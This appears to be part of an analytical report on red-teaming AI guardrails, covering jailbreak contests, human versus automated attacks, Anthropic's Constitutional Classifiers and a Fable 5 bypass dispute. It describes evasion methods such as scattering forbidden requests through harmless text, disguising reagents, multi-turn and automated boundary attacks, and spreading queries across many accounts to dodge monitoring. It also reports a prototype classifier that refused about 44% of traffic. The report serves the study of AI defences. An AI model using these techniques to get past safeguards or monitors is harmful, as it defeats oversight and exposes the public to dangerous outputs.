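Competitions also supply attacks for later tests. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the target model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, points to the same pattern. A team that can run only one round of human testing may therefore learn more by running it on the strongest version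 of its system.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed the email contest's attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time on MetaSecAlign, although standard benchmarks had put the attack success rate for that model below 5%.

### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, using tasks from AgentDojo as they had in their automated search. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, both prompting defences, and 69 against MELON.

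The success rates per submission are hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% with it. The rate was probably higher with the detector because people reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended version, not because the detector helped them.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both had attacked. For each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. But the human result combines the best attempts of many people, usually several hundred per scenario at most, whereas the program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say several independent runs would probably have helped the program a lot.

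Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, or about 22 scenarios, compared with 20 for the program, which did better than the other two people. The crowd's total is more relevant to a public product that anybody can attack. For a team deciding whether to hire one expert or run a search program, the more useful comparison is with the individual results, which show little difference.

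Hired specialists had beaten automated attacks by a much wider margin in 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced red-teamers 240 requests and up to 30 minutes on each to get a harmful answer. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An AI classifier made a final check.

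| Defence | Requests broken by people | Requests broken by at least one of six programs | Average time of a successful human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |

Against a fourth defence, CYGNET, people succeeded with 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but under different test conditions.

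Part of the gap comes from the rules, which let people converse over several turns but required each program to succeed with one message. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. The defences had mostly faced single-message attacks, so the experiment identified a method of attack that their developers had hardly tested.

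### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading AI systems, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures red-teaming effort in hours. By December 2025, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

In one area, biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak has become much slower. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a model released in 2024 or 2025, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another model released six months later. The jailbreaks got the two models to comply 98% and 89% of the time, respectively.

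The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours were spent developing a new one. If the new attack were published, the next person might also need only minutes, at least until the company fixed it. The comparison therefore shows that known attacks no longer worked, but not that every later attacker would need seven hours.

Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the institute gave figures for several comparisons:

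| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: about 5 hours |
| Company, same type of request | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute also reports that a model with freely downloadable weights took 20 minutes. It attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards, because more capable models were hardly more resistant. A company that reports strong safeguards and users who post harmful answers online the same day can both be right if they tested different types of request.

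The 2026 figures do not clearly continue the trend. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but this was for cybersecurity, so it cannot be compared directly with the seven hours for biology. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch. The testers developed some within hours, but they had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge that ordinary users lack.

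The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost in money instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions and reports that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Read separately, this result and the institute's could give quite different impressions of GPT-5.6, but they are compatible because the institute had more access and tested pre-launch versions.

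### What hours without a break mean

Suppose a company announces that testers spent 200 hours attacking its guardrail and found nothing. The result is much stronger if two experts spent 100 hours each than if 100 people spent two hours each, because none of the 100 would have reached the seventh hour, when the institute's expert succeeded. Readers can't tell from the total how the hours were divided, what the testers knew, or whether they could build on one another's work.

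Some targets also require red-teamers to know the subject as well as AI. Li and colleagues tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled with the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit. After a total of 240 hours, the red-teamers had recovered answers to 51% of the 43 questions, twice as many as the six programs combined. Biologists might have recovered more answers or worked faster.

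Average times to success are also flawed because they leave out failed attempts. In the biology test, a successful attempt took 20.5 minutes on average. That is less than eight hours for 22 questions, so most of the 240 hours presumably went into failures. RR was the hardest to break of the three defences in the earlier table, but successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT. Davies himself calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". He adds that attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defences have improved, so equal times in different years can hide real progress.

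Incentives and secrecy can make a system look stronger than it is. A tester with a valuable technique may save it for a larger prize, or keep it secret so that the company doesn't fix the flaw. Confidentiality rules protect the public from dangerous attacks, but they can also stop testers from combining ideas, as attackers on an open forum would. Tired or bored testers tend to repeat themselves, so the last hours of a long exercise may add less than the first. Organisers could record when each new idea appeared to see whether testers were still trying new ones at the end.

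*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a challenge from early 2026 that closely resembled the email team's situation. The organiser gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails. The total later reached 6,000 attempts, and the secret never leaked.

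If the 6,000 trials had been independent, the formula for clean tests would put the bypass rate below about 0.05%. But they were far from independent, and they were also easier to resist than a real attack. Most senders tried once and got little or no reply to learn from. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping emails as probable injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An assistant in ordinary use would receive a single malicious email among hundreds of harmless ones, with no such warning.

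Irarrázaval thinks that an attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations of an attack at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) takes the result as a sign that companies' training against injections is working. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out that a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

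### What different testers tend to find

Crowds are good at finding unexpected approaches because hundreds of people start from different ideas. They also repeat a lot of each other's work, and organisers have little control over where people spend their effort. Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit one source of bias by giving the models random pseudonyms, so that participants saw different models at the top of the list.

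Because Li and colleagues hired specialists, they could set the same time limit for every request and have each result reviewed. This makes their comparison of defences more controlled than one from an open contest. But their red-teamers had similar backgrounds, and a small group can share blind spots.

Government testers are most useful where secrecy or restricted access would keep others out. They can test a model before its release, work with dangerous subject matter, see parts of the safeguards that the public cannot, and compare companies. Their published accounts usually leave out the details of the attacks, so outsiders have to trust their judgement about how serious a weakness is.

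AI attackers can try far more attacks than people can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used automated attacks to test three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A program can also repeat exactly the same test on the next version of a model.

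The advantage people had over programs in 2025 may not have lasted. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gray Swan's *Latest News* also reports a December 2025 study of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into computer networks. Specially built AI agents in that study outperformed most human professionals at lower cost.

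Human and automated red-teaming also build on each other. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful Phase 2 attacks into 12 families, then used those families to generate 500 new attacks. Without further refinement, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

The email team could therefore run a search program first and fix the weaknesses it finds, so that the team doesn't pay people to rediscover them. Then it could give two or three outsiders a full description of the classifier and a few days each, and pay for each distinct technique instead of each successful email. OpenAI tests new models such as GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and the team could likewise add every successful email to its fixed test set.

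## One guardrail's record from research version to production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer public record than most of the guardrails discussed so far, which appeared in one test of one version. Since January 2025, the company has published results for a prototype, several successors and a system it calls production-grade. Bounty hunters and government testers have attacked many of these versions. The results are easy to misread because figures for different versions often appear side by side.

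The classifiers target only help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker has only basic scientific training and needs detailed, correct answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works once would not help such a person much, so Anthropic concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks.

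### A prototype that refused too much

To build the classifiers, developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. An LLM then writes many example prompts and answers for each rule, and software creates more by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Engineers train one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

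In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype guardrail on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by inviting 405 people to attack it. About 183 of them actively took part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the attacks.

An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. Willison (2025) objected at the time that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help, but considers such threats less likely.

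One report at first seemed to answer everything because a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The classifier was right, but the attacker still got the text, so testing the classifier alone would have missed the problem.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its developers had set the thresholds to favour robustness. A guardrail that refuses that much is far easier to make robust, so those thousands of hours of testing are weak evidence of how robust a usable version would be.

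### The improved version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, expanded the list of permitted topics, made the training data more varied and recalibrated the thresholds. This version still added 23.7% to computing requirements and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which limited its use. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

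Of the two figures in the paper's abstract, the red-team hours were spent attacking the prototype, while the 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from the improved version, whose robustness had been measured only with automated tests. The refusal figure is also based on few cases, since 0.38 points in a sample of 5,000 conversations is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the rise was not statistically significant.

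In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

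Anthropic later estimated that the four had needed 50 hours on average, and that each had needed at least 33. The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours, so at most a third of them could have spent 33 hours or more. A shorter contest might well have ended before anyone succeeded.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer had enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

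### Into production

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers' first production use, in May 2025. They guarded Claude Opus 4 and at first covered only biological weapons.

The new classifiers were smaller than those from the public challenge and had a stricter limit on false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Part of its evidence for them came from fixed tests. On a set of successful attacks from the first bounty, for example, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the new classifiers.

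People also tested the newer classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a programme offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme then moved to Opus 4. This and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had remedies.

Anthropic expected more jailbreaks, so it planned to rely partly on quick repairs. After someone reports a jailbreak, an LLM writes variations on it and engineers retrain the classifier on those. In a trial with about 16,000 red-team prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut attack success on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining also raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took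 another hour or two, although deployment could take days. Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

The British and American governments' testers had much more access than bounty hunters did. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received models without safeguards, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the system's architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

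### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses in the separate prompt and answer classifiers. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and have the model put them together. An attacker could also get disguised answers, such as ones that called reagents "food flavorings".

These tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to.

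The remedy was a guardrail that reads the prompt and answer together, which Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange classifier. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier also worked well when given the answer as well. It used more compute than the older design because a larger model now had to read every answer. Red-teamers found one jailbreak that got all eight test questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model, and it took 100 hours to develop. They had found four such jailbreaks in the older design, which took 27 hours on average.

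### Making it cheap

The next version was the two-stage cascade. Its first stage is a classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the main one, screens everything and passes roughly 10% to the second stage. The first stage needs a low threshold because the second never receives an attack that the first one misses.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although an updated second-stage classifier on its own would have cut compute about threefold. The first stage used most of the remaining compute. If the main classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses a third of a unit on every exchange and the second uses one unit on a tenth of them, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total.

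Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe. At each token t, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. They calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

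Training the probe is harder than running it because each training exchange has a single label, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm in that paragraph towards 50%, because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful".

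Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also gave each position a weight in the training error, based on its averaged score z̄_t:

weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

Positions with scores of −3, 0 and 4 would get weights of about 0.1%, 1.8% and 98.1%. The innocent opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, a score of 4 is a confident false alarm, and nearly all of the correction goes to lowering it. This suits live use, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

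On about 7,000 saved red-team exchanges, the probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test was fixed, and nobody had written those attacks to fool the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Derya and Sunar manipulated the activations that JBShield monitored, but they had full access to the model, which Claude's users do not have.

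### Combining two different scores

In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted combination of the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a disguised attack gets −1 from the classifier and 3 from the probe. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45, or 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the system would block the attack even though the classifier alone would have let it through.

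As with two guardrails that each make their own decision, combining scores helps most when the errors differ. If both scores have errors with variance σ² and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the error of their simple average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if they are identical (ρ = 1). Two text classifiers trained on the same data are likely to misclassify the same wording, whereas a probe uses a different signal.

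The saved exchanges fit this explanation. The probe and the main classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the main classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which makes the results look too good. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the main classifier, so the bias is probably small.

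### Shadow deployment and the four versions compared

In a shadow deployment, a guardrail scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but does not block anything. Developers learn how often it would refuse real requests.

Anthropic's final system ran in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of it. It would have escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges and refused about 500. Some of those 500 could be real attacks, so somebody has to check the flagged exchanges to find the false positive rate. A shadow deployment also cannot show how attackers would respond to refusals, because it doesn't refuse anything.

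The table compares the four versions in the January 2026 paper. A high-risk finding is a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals treat findings as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution.

| Version | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Findings per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Refusals on real traffic |
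|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

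The final version uses about 1/29 as much computation as the first one in the table. Anthropic estimates that this is roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by about a third across the versions in the table, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one. Anthropic's larger figure, an 87% drop, compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the small sample in early 2025.

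### Whether the final version is harder to break

All four intervals overlap, and the drop from 13 jailbreaks to 1 could be chance. If the final version were exactly as easy to break as the first, the 14 jailbreaks would tend to divide in proportion to the queries sent to each version, and the final version would receive one or none of them about 15% of the time. If red-teamers had sent 695,000 queries to each version and found jailbreaks at the rates they actually did, the split would have been about 13 to 3 or 4, which chance would produce only 1% to 2% of the time.

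There is somewhat better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The three versions that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 queries in total. If they were just as vulnerable as the first version, a difference in rates at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats findings as independent when one skilled person can produce several.

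The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Four of the 13 findings against the first version were universal at the half-detail standard. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none roughly a third of the time. The unusable prototype had also allowed no universal jailbreaks a year earlier, over more hours of red-teaming, although *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the January 2026 result as the first time Anthropic's method had allowed none.

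The conditions also changed between versions. The last two versions guarded different models and were tested in a revised bounty, in which four of the eight questions were new. The top prize rose to $35,000 and participants could practise on the old questions, which should have helped attackers. But the revised bounty paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions, so people may have submitted fewer of the partial jailbreaks that count as high-risk. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of guarded model matters little, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Nobody has measured the effects of the other changes.

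A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. No participant found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final version might have withstood those experts, but its bounty result is not enough to show that it would have.

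### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that got past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries. The institute ran it on accounts exempt from bans, according to its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten the classifiers without inside information, and that this one would have qualified for its bounty. The $330 does not include developing the attack, which the institute says took months. The institute adds that the classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people who can afford fewer queries. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. The attack also defeated OpenAI's prompt classifier for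 GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replicated the attack and developed countermeasures.

The attack probably faced an older version of the system, so it does not directly contradict the January 2026 results. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, give the date of the classifiers they attacked as 27 November 2025. The final system was deployed four days later in shadow, where it blocked nothing, so another version was presumably still protecting users. It is unclear whether the final system would have resisted the attack. Its published red-teaming is weak evidence that it would, because it consisted of 198,000 attempts by people in a bounty programme.

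The attack also exposes a flaw in counting findings per query. One universal jailbreak in 660,000 queries is a rate of 0.0015 per 1,000, lower than any in the table, so the classifiers would look stronger than ever even though a program had broken them for $330. Queries are a reasonable unit of effort for people, who spent about half a minute on each one in the final bounty, but each of the program's queries cost a twentieth of a cent.

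### Monitoring across many requests

Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of attack. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can block a query, but it doesn't take that block into account when judging the next one. The search for a jailbreak triggers a great many blocks, so a system that counts them can detect the search before it succeeds. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

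Counting flags per user can separate most users from such a program. If the classifiers flag 0.05% of harmless requests at random, a user who makes 1,000 harmless requests would get 0.5 flags on average, and only about 2 in 10,000 such users would get five or more. A program with half of its queries blocked would reach five flags after about ten queries. In practice, flags on harmless requests cluster, because a biologist, for example, may ask many similar questions. A person should therefore review an account before the company bans it.

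Anthropic already had some of this in place. It reports that since May 2025 it has run slower, stronger classifiers over stored conversations, within privacy and data retention limits, to find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. It also routinely bans accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds.

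Attackers can respond by using more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who evade the company's regional restrictions with networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that is banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If an attacker spread 660,000 queries over 20,000 accounts, each account would send only 33, so a monitor would also have to link accounts, for example through shared payment details or near-identical prompts. The email team faces a smaller version of the same problem, because an attacker can send each test email from a new address.

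Monitoring also requires logs of flagged traffic, and Anthropic kept none for part of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which the company disclosed in August 2026. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking classifiers and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts with a newer model, and staff read the most worrying ones that red-teaming did not explain. They found no clear misuse, but the company concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

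## What deployed guardrails have met in use

A bounty has set questions, selected testers and an end date, but once a guardrail is in use, anyone can try any attack on it. The results become known only if someone notices and reports them. Reported incidents can reveal attack routes that earlier tests did not cover, and they show what happens when a company has to repair a guardrail while people depend on it.

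### Claude Fable 5's first three days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that screen for hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

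That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that the earlier Constitutional Classifiers flagged in their shadow deployment, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions would contain a flag. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects, including ordinary security work.

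An external bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations found none on long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Fable 5 also complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks that another partner sent, whether the requests were plain or used any of 30 published jailbreak techniques.

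Amazon's researchers then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This is consistent with the bounty result, because a search for universal jailbreaks provides little evidence about narrow ones.

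The model also had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, far more than the bounty had testers. If 100,000 users each spent six minutes rewording a blocked request, they would together spend ten times as many hours as the bounty's testers did.

According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without the department's approval. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

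Accounts conflict about the hours before the order. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials called at 1 p.m. to demand that the company take the models down within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat.

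### The repair and its side effect

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, an improved classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may contain some information but too little detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement gives no figure for the increase.

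The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

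The 99% figure comes from testing against a known attack after engineers had trained the classifier to stop it. It shows that the repair worked on that technique, but an attacker who reads about the repair will try a different one.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of Fable 5's false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block certain requests that it considers probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls this buffer the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

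Invented scores can illustrate the reason. Suppose that requests that would really help an attacker score above 0.7. An attacker who disguises a harmful request so that its score falls from 0.75 to 0.65 gets it past a threshold of 0.7, but not past one of 0.4. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

An attacker can still bypass the edge of the margin, for example by lowering a request's score from 0.45 to 0.35. The guardrail has then failed to do what its developers set it to do, but the attacker has gained only something the developers would have been willing to allow. Anthropic classes Amazon's finding as this kind of bypass. A count of bypasses therefore means little without a measure of how serious each one is, so Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with other companies.

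After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. In the table, "dual use" means work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
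| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Amazon's finding is hard to place in these categories. One of the outputs demonstrated an exploit, and the list puts exploit development among the things to block. The bypass is therefore minor only if weaker models could have written the same code, as Anthropic argues. The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do, so it will move as they improve.

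The detailed list came out after the dispute, so outsiders could not have used it to judge Amazon's report when it arrived. If the email team wants a safety margin, then before anyone tests the classifier it should write down which messages it blocks only as a precaution. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide after each bypass that the message was harmless anyway.

### How serious the bypass was

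Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. Several models less capable than Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

A bypass adds little to an attacker's abilities if anyone can get the same output from a public model. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the published comparison is too narrow to support that. It covers only the outputs in the report, and Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and previously known. Weaker models can find easy flaws too, so a more informative test would use the technique on flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find.

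Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small bypass matters more when the model behind the guardrail is more powerful. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of Mythos's ability anyone could reach through this bypass.

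Some officials objected to the company's reaction as much as to the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source also called the company "overly confident". A senior official made a similar complaint in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

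The severity of the government's response is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was, because the order may also have had other causes. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic says officials did not raise this when they discussed the bypass. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the government saw a risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence. According to an account cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision at all.

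Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than the flaw. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders need a model to answer.

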